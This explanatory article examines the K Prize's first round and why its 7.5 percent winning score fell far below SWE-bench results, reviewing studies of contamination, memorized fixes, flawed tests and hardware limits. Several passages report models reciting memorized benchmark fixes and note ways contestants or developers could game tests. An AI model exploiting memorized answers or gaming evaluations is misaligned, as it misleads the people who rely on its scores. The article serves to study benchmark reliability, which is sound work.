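# The first K Prize round of 2025 and the debate over its 7.5 percent winning score

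## What was the K Prize, and who won its first round?

The K Prize is a contest in which open-source AI systems try to fix newly reported problems in public software projects. Its first round closed in March 2025, and the winner, announced that July, scored about 7.5 percent. The best published scores at the time on SWE-bench Verified, a similar test, were near 75 percent.

The K Prize, short for Konwinski Prize, is named after Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. In December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Konwinski promised $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90 percent on a new version of SWE-bench, his favorite benchmark. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who created SWE-bench, joined him on stage, as did D. Sculley, the chief executive of Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts machine learning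 contests and would host this one. The K Prize takes most of its testing method from SWE-bench.

### How a SWE-bench task works

Much open-source software is stored on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a written post called an issue. Someone later writes a fix and submits it for the project's maintainers to approve. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these issues and fixes into test questions. The SWE-bench website lists 2,294 questions, all from 12 projects written in the programming language Python.

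OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from an issue that somebody has already fixed. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the fix, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system has never seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes only if the patch deals with the issue. The second group passes both before and after the real fix, and catches patches that repair one thing but break another. There is no partial credit, so a system's score (its resolve rate) is the share of issues for which its patch passes every test.

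One of the tasks comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user had noticed that Django's login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The human fix was two lines that end the login check early if the username or password is missing. Those lines are easy to write, but a system also has to find where they belong in a large body of unfamiliar code and keep ordinary logins working. Most serious attempts therefore use a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps.

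Some of the 2,294 tasks had tests that required details the issue never mentioned, so a good fix could fail. Other issues were vague enough to have several reasonable readings, but their tests accepted only one. Some tests could also fail because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independently reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting subset of 500 tasks that August. According to SWE-bench, the reviewers checked that each issue was clear, its tests were correct and a solver had enough information to succeed.

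Commentators compared the K Prize's 7.5 percent with a 75 percent score on this cleaned-up set. Verified is a fairer test than the original and probably an easier one, since systems lose fewer marks on questions that nobody could have answered.

### A test that does not exist yet

The answers are also public, a weakness that checking the questions did not fix. Test problems or their solutions can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. This can raise the model's score without improving its ability. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorize anything, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Konwinski complained that entrants could train on SWE-bench's published test set, and that most models had been trained on the same GitHub projects anyway.

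The K Prize avoids this by collecting its test problems after teams submit their entries. Teams hand in complete systems by a deadline, after which nobody can change them. Over roughly the next three months, the organizers collect new GitHub issues, using an adapted version of SWE-bench's collection pipeline, and then run the entries on those issues. The models cannot have trained on the answers, because nobody had written them when training stopped. Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, described the result as a test that does not yet exist when teams submit their models.

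That addresses memorization, but an entry could still look up the answer. A SWE-bench task needs an issue with a known fix, and by grading time the fixes to the new issues are public on GitHub. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes Kaggle's standard protection, which is to run entries on isolated machines with no network access.

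A team could still cheat by finding real bugs in popular projects, training a model on the fixes, and reporting the bugs only after the freeze, in the hope that the organizers would pick them. This would take a lot of work and be unlikely to succeed. A more serious limit is that when a new issue comes from a famous project, a model trained on GitHub data was probably trained on that project's code. The contest therefore tests new problems in code that may be familiar to the model. That seems reasonable, since working programmers know their own codebases too, but the problems are less novel than "never seen before" suggests.

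### The case for contests

In their position paper for ICML 2025, another large machine learning conference, Sculley and colleagues argue generally for designs like this one and include the K Prize among their examples. All the authors did the work at Kaggle, which matters because they conclude that contests on platforms such as Kaggle should be the gold standard for evaluating generative AI.

Researchers used to split a pool of examples in two, train a machine learning model on one part, and test it on the other. Since both parts come from the same source, a good test score is decent evidence that the model will do well on further examples from that source. Researchers reused the same test sets for years, and this did surprisingly little harm. When a team collected new test images for ImageNet, a famous collection of labeled photographs, the older models ranked in almost the same order as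 before.

Sculley and colleagues think that language models break this arrangement. What people want to know about such a model is whether it can handle a task unlike anything it has met, and to find that out, testers need questions that are deliberately different from the training data. With a model trained on an enormous share of the internet, who can say what counts as different? Every major language model that the Kaggle staff had tested knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. They therefore propose a blunt rule of thumb: treat a test as leaked from the moment that anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. ("Leakage" is their wider term for any flaw that lets a model use information it should not have. Contamination is the kind that comes through training data.)

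Scientists normally want a test that anyone can download and run again, but under this rule a test becomes invalid as soon as it is published. Sculley and colleagues accept that drawback and prefer a trustworthy result to a repeatable one. A contest partly makes up for it, because hundreds of teams face the same unseen problems at the same time, so their scores can be compared directly. The idea predates the K Prize. In a contest called CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them, and the organizers graded the predictions months later against newly published findings.

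The argument about contamination is hard to fault, because a test made after the deadline is about as clean as a test can be. But contests can leak answers in other ways, and Sculley and colleagues give embarrassing examples from Kaggle's own past. In a contest about spotting alien signals in radio data, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. In one about predicting earthquakes, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the test data. To their credit, Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that each contest has more ways to go wrong than to go right, even though their paper recommends contests.

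Their reply on deadlines is less convincing. Critics might object that a cutoff date shuts out good entries. Sculley and colleagues answer that whenever they combined the submissions to a Kaggle contest, the result was little or no better than the top entries alone, so the contest had already got nearly everything out of the data. That is evidence about the teams that entered, using the tools they had then, but it doesn't show what a model released a month after the deadline would have scored, and AI coding was changing quickly in 2025. They partly concede this elsewhere in the paper when they recommend treating any evaluation as a result from one point in time. They were also writing before the K Prize had produced a final score, so they could endorse only its design.

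### Why open models, and why a prize

In his launch post, Konwinski said he wanted to measure how AI coders perform when they cannot cheat, show a better way to run a benchmark, and advance AI in the open.

The last of these explains the entry rules. The contest accepted only open-source code and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This excluded the closed systems of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a large omission given that many readers later took the contest as a verdict on AI coding in general. Konwinski's reasons were mostly about community. He had worked at Berkeley on Apache Spark, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data, and he wanted entrants to have the same experience of building on one another's work and being part of something larger than themselves. He also told Albergotti that he hoped to encourage "small AI",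 in which independent developers look for more elegant methods while the big companies accumulate data and computing power. Entrants could build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and Kaggle supplied computing power to people who could not afford it.

The rule also has a practical reason, though Konwinski did not give it in the post. A contest built on frozen entries more or less has to use models that the organizers can keep on their own machines. Nobody outside a company can freeze a model that runs on the company's servers, and the company might update it after the deadline. The organizers would also have to send every test question to those servers, which counts as a leak under the Kaggle rule of thumb.

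Konwinski had seen a prize work when the Netflix Prize, which was also worth $1 million and based on real data, inspired his friend Matei Zaharia to create Spark. In early 2024, Konwinski had the idea of combining a contest with SWE-bench. He put together a team to adapt the pipeline that collects the issues and to make the grading run on Kaggle's infrastructure. Yang and Jimenez advised on the pipeline.

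### The first round

Konwinski put up the prize money himself. The total pool could range from $100,000 to $1,225,000, depending on the top scores. First place was worth at least $50,000 regardless of the winning score, and the first entry to pass 90 percent would earn $1 million.

When the contest opened, the best score on SWE-bench was 55 percent, according to Albergotti, far short of 90 percent. SWE-bench also had public answers and allowed closed models. Albergotti quoted a commenter who pointed out that an AI able to win the $1 million would be worth several orders of magnitude more. Konwinski seems to have known this. He said he wanted to get people to stay up late working on the problem, and the guaranteed $50,000 makes more sense for that purpose than the $1 million does.

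Entries closed on 12 March 2025. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski thanked the 616 teams, warned that the benchmark was not easy, and said that the first winners would be announced on 11 June. The test issues could only be collected after entries closed, so nobody could know the real scores for three months. The results came out on 23 July, six weeks later than planned. The reason for the delay is unclear.

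Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round with a score of 7.5 percent and received $50,000, according to dig.watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. That is the guaranteed minimum for first place. The $1 million went unclaimed and remained on offer for later rounds.

Rocha de Andrade's entry reportedly ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has about 32 billion parameters, almost certainly far fewer than the commercial models at the top of the SWE-bench rankings that summer. Little else about the method is documented. It is not clear whether the entry wrote and submitted a single patch, chose among several, or wrote its own tests to check its work first.

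The runners-up are just as obscure, but the contest tracker clist.by, which dates the Konwinski Prize to 23 July 2025, lists an entrant who finished 13th with a score of 0.00. The site shows scores to two decimal places, so that entrant may have had a very small positive score. At most 12 of the 616 teams can have scored high enough to show above 0.00.

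## Why was 7.5 percent so far below the SWE-bench scores of 2025?

Konwinski wrote in his announcement that the winning entry had fixed 9 of the 120 issues in the test. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, compared that 7.5 percent with the top SWE-bench scores, which were 75 percent on Verified and 34 percent on the full set. The Verified figure is close to OpenAI's, which puts the best score at 74.9 percent around August 2025.

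Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, wrote that he had always wondered "how the leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public". Answering that would require testing the systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard with new issues. The K Prize ran different systems on new issues, with smaller machines and less time, so the drop from 75 to 7.5 percent combines several effects. Most of them lowered the score, and the small model and short time limit probably mattered most.

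The 34 percent top score on the full SWE-bench may be a closer match for the K Prize than the 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The full set still includes the flawed tasks that OpenAI removed to make Verified, and the K Prize collected its issues in much the same way as the full set. Compared with 34 percent, the winner was behind by a factor of four and a half instead of ten. However, developers submit to the two rankings separately, so the 34 percent may belong to a weaker system, and part of the gap between the two SWE-bench scores could have nothing to do with the tasks.

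### How much could be luck?

A score based on 120 issues is quite noisy. If the issues are a random draw from all those the organizers might have collected, and a system fixes a share p of n issues, the standard error (roughly, how far the score would typically move on another draw) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the winning score, this is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 120), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval, which works better than adding and subtracting two standard errors when a score is close to zero, runs from about 4 to 14 percent.

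The winner was probably a bit lucky too, since the winning score is the highest of many noisy ones. A system that fixes 5 percent of such issues on average has about a 15 percent chance of fixing nine or more out of 120.

The gap with Verified is too large to be due to luck, however. A score of 75 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the two scores are 67.5 points apart, more than 20 times their combined standard error. Sampling error matters much more for comparisons within the K Prize. Each issue was worth 0.83 points, so a winning score of 10 percent in a later round of the same size would mean only three more issues fixed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

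### Did wrong patches cost points?

SWE-bench doesn't penalize wrong patches, so a system might as well submit something for every issue. The K Prize may have deducted points for them. A copy of the contest tracker clist.by from before the final results shows an entrant in 526th place with a score of −1, and a resolve rate can't be negative. The score could also be a placeholder for an entry that had crashed or was still waiting for a grade.

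The 13th-place score of 0.00 is a second hint that the scoring included a penalty. Fixing one of the 120 issues would give a resolve rate of 0.0083, which rounds to 0.01. So if the contest ranked entries by resolve rate and the site rounds in the usual way, the entrant in 13th place and everyone ranked lower fixed nothing. That would be a remarkably bad result for so many teams, even with weak models, unless many entries broke down. A penalty would make it less strange, because an entry could fix an issue or two and lose the points elsewhere.

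Neither hint proves anything, and the scoring formula remains unsettled. The formula matters because a penalty for wrong patches would change which systems do well. An invented rule could give 1 point for a correct patch, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a skipped issue, then divide the total by the number of issues, so an entry that got every issue wrong would score −1. With 120 issues, a system that patches all of them and gets 18 right has a resolve rate of 15 percent, but it scores (18 − 102) / 120, or −0.70. A system that submits only 12 patches and gets 9 right has a resolve rate of 7.5 percent and scores (9 − 3) / 120, or 0.05. The second system wins, although the first fixed twice as many issues.

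Konwinski's "9 out of 120" counts fixed issues, so the 7.5 percent is a resolve rate, like the SWE-bench scores, whichever formula decided the ranking. But if wrong patches did lose points, sensible entrants would have built systems that skipped most issues, and the winner might have fixed several more without that penalty.

### New issues, perhaps with less checking

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that OpenAI hired 93 developers for the review that produced SWE-bench Verified. It is unclear how much the K Prize issues were checked in this way. If they were checked little, some were probably impossible to solve from the description alone, which would lower every entrant's score. Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong patches, which raises scores.

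Faulty issues would have to be very common to explain the gap by themselves. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of the issues in a new test set were faulty, a system that fixed 75 percent of the sound issues and none of the faulty ones would score 45 percent. For the same system to score 7.5 percent, 90 percent of the issues would have to be faulty.

Because the K Prize used new issues, its entries lost whatever help contamination gives on Verified. Developers had also been tuning coding agents on SWE-bench's 12 projects since 2023 and could learn from the agents' failures there, while K Prize teams had to build for issues that nobody had reported yet.

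The 120 issues may also have been harder, or easier, than the ones in SWE-bench. Sculley and colleagues, who favor fresh tests, warn that people who keep changing a test set must be careful not to be "moving the goal posts". Running a leading commercial system on the same 120 issues would be a good check. A score of 60 percent would mean the issues were reasonable and the entries were weak, while 15 percent would mean either that the issues were very hard or that the Verified scores had been badly inflated.

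### Four small GPUs and about five minutes

Konwinski, the contest's organizer, said in remarks carried by ITC.ua that the K Prize ran offline with limited computing, which favored smaller and more open models. He said he liked this because it leveled the playing field. He also said that the results would have been different if the big labs had entered their largest models, so he did not regard 7.5 percent as the best that AI could do on these issues.

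The exact limits are less certain. When the contest opened, a commenter online put them at four L4 GPUs and about four to six minutes per issue, and thought a score of 90 percent was practically impossible under those conditions. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models, and the L4 is one of Nvidia's smaller ones for data centers. The organizers have not confirmed that these limits applied to the final run. At that pace, the full test of 120 issues would take 8 to 12 hours, which is plausible.

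If the commenter was right, the hardware largely determined the size of the model. An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four have 96. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, leaving some room for the code it has to process. A model with 70 billion takes up 140 and doesn't fit unless it is compressed, which usually reduces its quality. The largest open-weight models had hundreds of billions of parameters and were too large to use.

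The time limit probably hurt scores just as much. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the chips have to read all of the model's parameters from memory. An L4 reads about 300 gigabytes per second. Four of them working together could read a 64-gigabyte model about 19 times per second, which allows fewer than 6,000 tokens in five minutes. That is around 4,000 words to reason about the issue, find the right file, write a patch and check it. Compressing the parameters to a quarter of their size would raise the limit to perhaps 22,000 tokens. A team could also run several attempts at once, since each read of the parameters can produce a token for every attempt, but that doesn't make any single attempt longer. These are rough upper limits, and real systems are slower.

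Systems tested on SWE-bench can use far more tokens. When the research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it allows a model 2 million tokens of reading and writing, plus 20 million for rereading text already processed. A model has to submit its work as it stands only if it passes one of those limits. The comparison with 6,000 tokens is unfair in one respect, because models read much faster than they write. Still, an agent with millions of tokens can search through a project, try a fix, run the tests, read the error message and start again, perhaps dozens of times, while in five minutes on four L4s it might manage a few of those steps.

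The lack of internet access ruled out commercial models and also prevented agents from looking up documentation. The missing documentation probably mattered little, since most of what a solver needs is in the issue and the project's code.

### Was the model simply too small?

Model size explains only part of the gap, because other open models of moderate size did much better on Verified in 2025. Meta's Llama3-SWE-RL-70B scored 41.0 percent, and SWE-Swiss-32B, which has about as many parameters as the K Prize winner's model, scored 60.2 percent. SWE-Swiss started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model in the same Alibaba family as the winner's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

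Training made much of the difference. The SWE-Swiss developers first trained their model on selected examples covering the whole process of resolving an issue. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to improve the hardest part, writing the repair. A patch earned the reward only if it passed the project's own tests. In their method, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Meta also used reinforcement learning, but based the reward on how closely the model's patch resembled the human one, which takes less computation than running tests.

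Meta's score also depended on repeated attempts. Its system generated 500 candidate patches for each issue, then used tests to help choose which one to submit. To generate that many in five minutes, a K Prize entry would have had to write a patch every 0.6 seconds, on chips that had barely enough memory for the model.

The closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's own scores on Verified. In late 2024, researchers building SWE-Gym, a collection of practice tasks for coding agents, found that the model resolved 7.0 percent of Verified tasks with a standard agent and no extra training. It reached 20.6 percent after they trained it on a few hundred examples of agents successfully fixing issues, and 32.0 percent when they also let it make several attempts and had another trained model choose the best one.

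That 7.0 percent is almost the same as the K Prize result, and it comes from the test on which the best systems later scored 75 percent. The match is partly coincidence, since Rocha de Andrade put his own software around the model and had to work within the contest's limits. But the answers to the earlier test had been public all along, and Alibaba had trained the model on large amounts of GitHub code, yet it still scored only 7 percent. This makes it hard to defend the popular explanation that AI systems get 75 percent when the answers are public and 7.5 percent when they are not.

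The SWE-Gym results also suggest that K Prize entrants could have scored higher with extra training. The test's time limit didn't prevent this, because teams could train their models before the deadline on any computers they could get. But a team would have needed the money and expertise to do it in the three months the contest was open, and many entrants were presumably hobbyists working in the evenings. SWE-Swiss came out only after entries had closed.

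The most useful missing number is the winning entry's score on SWE-bench Verified under the same time limit. If it scored about 10 percent there, the weak model and the short time limit would explain nearly all of the gap. If it scored 30 percent, there would still be a large drop on the new issues, and contamination would be one of the main possible causes.

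## How much does contamination inflate SWE-bench scores?

In December 2024, Konwinski argued that SWE-bench's public answers and familiar projects made contamination likely, but he did not estimate how much it added to scores. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect.

A score can overstate a system's ability in three main ways. A developer may train the model on the test answers, either deliberately or by scraping a page that contains them. The model may also learn a fix from the project's later code, since a repair made in 2019 is often still in the copy a developer downloads in 2024. Finally, the issue text may reveal the solution, because people who report bugs often suggest fixes.

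Entries in the K Prize could not have drawn on the answers or later code, because neither existed when teams submitted them. But the contest doesn't prevent solutions from appearing in the issue text, since someone reporting a bug in April 2025 could include a fix just as easily as someone in 2019.

Systems can also cheat during the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the project history recorded after the issue, because a model could otherwise look up the human solution there.

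### The same models on old and new issues

The closest thing to a controlled version of the K Prize comparison comes from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that researchers at the cloud company Nebius keep updating with new GitHub issues. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025, when the K Prize was also starting to collect its issues. Every model used the same simple agent and prompts, and the scores are averages over five runs.

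| Model | Verified | New issues | Verified score ÷ new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.5 |

All seven models did worse on the new issues, but none came close to a tenfold drop. The model in the last row, which the K Prize winner reportedly used, lost about a third of its score, from a starting point of only 4.9 percent. Badertdinov and colleagues found that it often got stuck in formatting errors or made up the output of its own commands. A contest entrant could partly prevent these failures with better software around the model.

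Contamination probably doesn't explain all of these drops. Human reviewers checked the Verified tasks, while an automated pipeline collected the new ones, and some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions. The new tasks also come from a much wider range of projects.

The two DeepSeek rows are more suggestive, because they compare two versions of the same model on the same tasks. Between December and March, the model's Verified score rose by 4.5 points, while its score on new issues fell by 0.6, a change within the noise. A general improvement in programming should have raised both scores. The newer version may have learned some of the Verified answers, or DeepSeek may have trained it on tasks that resemble SWE-bench more than they resemble the new issues.

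### Testing what models remember

Another approach is to ask models questions they shouldn't be able to answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 was right 76 percent of the time on Verified. On issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch, the paper reports a best result of 53 percent, although its chart appears to show 56.

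File names are often easy to guess, and about a quarter of the issues mention the right path, so a model can score even 53 percent without access to the code. After Liang and colleagues removed issues containing file paths or import statements, o3 scored 70 percent on Verified and 47 percent on the outside projects. It scored 50 percent on mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's own 12 projects. o3's advantage on Verified therefore seems to come mainly from exposure to the old issues themselves, and much less from general familiarity with the projects. That is good news for the K Prize, which may have used new issues from familiar projects.

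*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) tested whether two Claude models could name every file that a fix changed. They succeeded on 63 to 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 8 to 19 percent of SWE-rebench tasks. Part of that gap is probably because fixes outside Verified change more files. When the models only had to name one correct file, they succeeded on 71 to 73 percent of Verified tasks and 30 to 39 percent of SWE-rebench tasks, which narrowed the gap to about two to one.

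Finding the file is only the start of a repair, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the fix from memory. They showed eight models the lines just before each changed passage in the Verified tasks. Each model exactly reproduced at least one passage of the real fix in between 11.7 and 31.6 percent of tasks. However, some fixes are a single line, which a good programmer might write without having seen it. Running the test on new issues would show how often models match a fix they haven't seen, but they ran it only on Verified.

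A model that can recite a fix may not rely on it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine Verified problems five times each in separate sessions, expecting its patches to repeat if it was remembering the fix and to vary if it was reasoning. On three problems it produced identical or nearly identical patches each time, with no analysis beforehand. Its patches varied on the other six, including one that Song had marked as contaminated because an earlier Claude model could quote a comment from the code that the fix removed. But nine hand-picked problems are a small sample, and a model might also repeat itself because a bug has one obvious two-line fix.

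### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the Verified projects unrecognizable without changing what the programs do. Their software renames files, functions and classes, so that a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also rewords the issue, and reorders and rewrites code near the bug.

Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. The 14.4 comes from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The largest drop on the full set was 11.2 points, when GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8 to 35.6 percent. Renaming caused most of the decline. On one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the real names and 217 with the disguised ones, and produced the same patch both times. Under a limit of about five minutes, like the one K Prize entries reportedly faced, that much extra searching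 could easily make an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve.

Strange names might make any code harder to work with, whether or not the model has seen it before. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues from March 2026, which GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training. The model solved 19 of them, or 17.3 percent, with or without the disguise. This suggests that strange names alone don't make code harder, but the numbers are small. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, as it did on Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 issues, so the check depends on a difference of four or five.

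GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8 percent on the undisguised Verified tasks, 2.7 times its 17.3 percent on new issues. Disguising the Verified tasks closed only 11 points of that 29.5-point gap. The model may remember some fixes well enough to recognize the tasks despite the new names. The new issues may also be harder or have more faulty tests.

### Removing the contaminated tasks

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much systems gain from fixes that remain in a project's later code. To test whether a model was trained on a project, the tool gives it the start of a snippet that recurs there and checks whether it can supply a word that is rare elsewhere. The tool then checks whether the task's fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. A task counts as contaminated if both tests are positive. For most of the top entries on Verified, 326 of the 500 tasks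 were removed as contaminated.

On the remaining tasks, the top ten entries' resolve rates were 5.2 to 11.8 percent lower in relative terms. The agent OpenHands, running Claude 4 Sonnet, had the largest drop, from 70.4 to 62.1 percent, or about 8 points.

The drops were 20 percent or more, again in relative terms, on tasks that reviewers expected to take a programmer one to four hours. This is the second-hardest group, and it is very small, though the hardest has only three tasks. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of 42 such tasks before the filtering and 6 of 25 after it, so two more successes would have almost erased the drop.

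The 11.8 percent drop is probably too high in one respect, because the tasks that survived the filter are harder on average. Reweighting to match Verified's original mix of difficulties reduces the drop to about 7.5 percent. But the 11.8 percent figure may also be too low, because the published SWE-bench answers still include fixes that later disappeared from the projects. Training on those answers would have contaminated the supposedly clean tasks too.

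In the most encouraging result, Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop in score between the two groups of tasks shrank from 42.5 percent for a 2023 model to 5.2 percent for a 2025 model. They concluded that newer models generalize better, which is plausible given how much coding agents have improved. But the drop would also shrink if newer models had learned the answers to both groups.

### Solutions in the issue text

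*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that an agent running GPT-4 had written and that passed all the tests on the full SWE-bench. For 82 of them, or 32.67 percent, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The share on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same, 37 of 112, so Verified's human review had not removed the problem.

A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that SWE-bench forbids leaderboard entries from using the comments. Some of the 82 solutions may therefore have been unavailable to entries that followed the rules. Still, Wu and colleagues found solution hints in the issue descriptions of 21 (also about a third) of the 61 tasks that passed their filter and that the top systems consistently solved.

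Whether these hints make a score misleading is debatable, since a human programmer would use them too. They probably explain little of the gap between SWE-bench and K Prize scores, because new issues presumably contain similar hints unless the organizers removed them.

Aleithan and colleagues also built a test from newer issues without leaked solutions. AutoCodeRover, an agent running GPT-4o, scored 3.83 percent on it, against 18.83 percent on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the lower one leaves out passing patches that the researchers judged to be wrong, and the leaderboard score counts them. GPT-3.5 with a simple retrieval tool scored higher on the new test even with the stricter count, rising from 0.17 to 0.55 percent.

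### Flawed tests push scores down

Contamination raises scores, but flawed tests can lower them by rejecting good patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the issue, such as the name of a new function. Other tests checked for additional features that were not in the issue.

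The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had already struggled with, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were invalid. On either estimate, a system that scored 75 percent in 2025 may have been scored several points too low.

OpenAI separately tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 recalled the two-line fix to Django's login check after getting part of the issue's title as a hint, and Gemini 3 Flash recited another task's description and fix when given only that task's ID. OpenAI published examples without a count, so they are good evidence of contamination but weak evidence of how much it affected scores.

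The two faults can also combine, because remembering the real fix may be the easiest way to pass a test that requires a name the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it wrote that Django might have added a parameter called "edit_only" around version 4.1, and the tests required that parameter.

This matters most for the highest scores. If all 82 flawed tasks could be solved only from memory, an uncontaminated system could score at most about 84 percent. By 2026, according to a discussion on Hacker News, Anthropic had reached 93.9 percent. Either many of the flawed tasks can be solved without memory, or its model remembered some answers. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up when the company filtered out tasks that seemed memorized.

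### Do low early scores rule out memorization?

Ofir Press (2026), a co-creator of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid. He points out that models score about zero when a benchmark first appears, which he takes to show that they haven't memorized the answers. He lists deliberate training on the answers separately.

He is right about the early scores. GPT-3.5 solved only 0.17 percent of the full SWE-bench, about 4 of 2,294 tasks, even though it had probably trained on code from many of the projects the tasks come from. According to Aleithan and colleagues, more than 94 percent of the issues were older than the training cutoffs of the models they considered.

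But a model that has partly memorized a fix still has to find the right file and write a valid patch, and early systems were bad at both. A stronger model could get more out of the same training data. In the recitation test run by Liang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced part of the real fix in 12.1 percent of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6 percent. Models trained after SWE-bench came out in 2023 could also have been trained on its published answers, which did not exist when GPT-3.5's training data ended. Press's argument from the near-zero scores in 2023 is a good reply to the claim that public code made SWE-bench worthless from the start, but those scores are weak evidence about a score of 75 percent in 2025.

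### How much of the tenfold gap is left?

None of the measured effects is nearly large enough to reduce a score of 75 percent to 7.5. The biggest overall drop that Wu and colleagues found among the top ten entries on Verified would reduce 75 to about 66 percent, and the 42.5 percent drop they found for a 2023 model would reduce it to 43. GPT-5.4-mini's proportional drop when Chen and colleagues disguised the code would give 57. The largest drop in the SWE-rebench table would give 40, even though it probably includes the effects of harder and less carefully checked tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's drop from Verified to the new issues of 2026 would give 28, still almost four times the K Prize score. These effects overlap, so multiplying them together would count some contamination twice.

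The SWE-rebench scores also allow a rough guess at what the winning entry would have scored on Verified. If its score fell by the same share on new issues as the plain Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's did, it would have scored about 11 or 12 percent on Verified under the same limits. Rocha de Andrade's software could have changed that ratio, but even if the entry had scored 20 percent on Verified, the weaker model, smaller machines and shorter time would still account for most of the gap.

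## What did the result show about coding agents?

In remarks that ITC.ua printed in translation, Konwinski said he was glad to have built a hard benchmark, because benchmarks have to be hard to mean anything. He said the hype about AI suggests people should be expecting AI doctors and lawyers, but that this wasn't true, and that failing to get past 10 percent was a reality check for him.

Konwinski didn't say in those remarks why the score was so far below the ones on SWE-bench. He had called contamination likely when he launched the contest, but he didn't claim that the score proved him right. He talked about difficulty and about the contest favoring small, open models. His announcement on X only congratulated "a solo builder from Brazil" and gave the number of fixed issues and the prize.

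The comment about doctors and lawyers is hard to reconcile with his admission that the big labs' largest models would have produced different results. People who expected AI lawyers in 2025 expected them from those models, not from one that fits on a few small chips. Perhaps he only meant that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a system can do a job, which is easier to defend.

### Did "top AI models" solve just 7.5 percent?

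The press mostly treated the score as a judgment on AI coding in general. According to dig.watch, "top AI models solved just 7.5% of coding tasks", and the result was a warning to companies trying to build AI software engineers. *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%* (Latif, 2025) took it as a sign of how far AI still had to go with real-world software problems. ITC.ua wrote that the score raised questions about how well AI coding works in practice, but also quoted Konwinski's remark about the big labs.

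The claim about top models is wrong. The rules shut out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Albergotti had reported, and the largest open-weight models were probably too big to enter. The 7.5 percent score belonged to the best entry from 616 teams, and most of the others scored lower. The same dig.watch article describes the contest as a challenge for smaller models, which seems to contradict its own summary.

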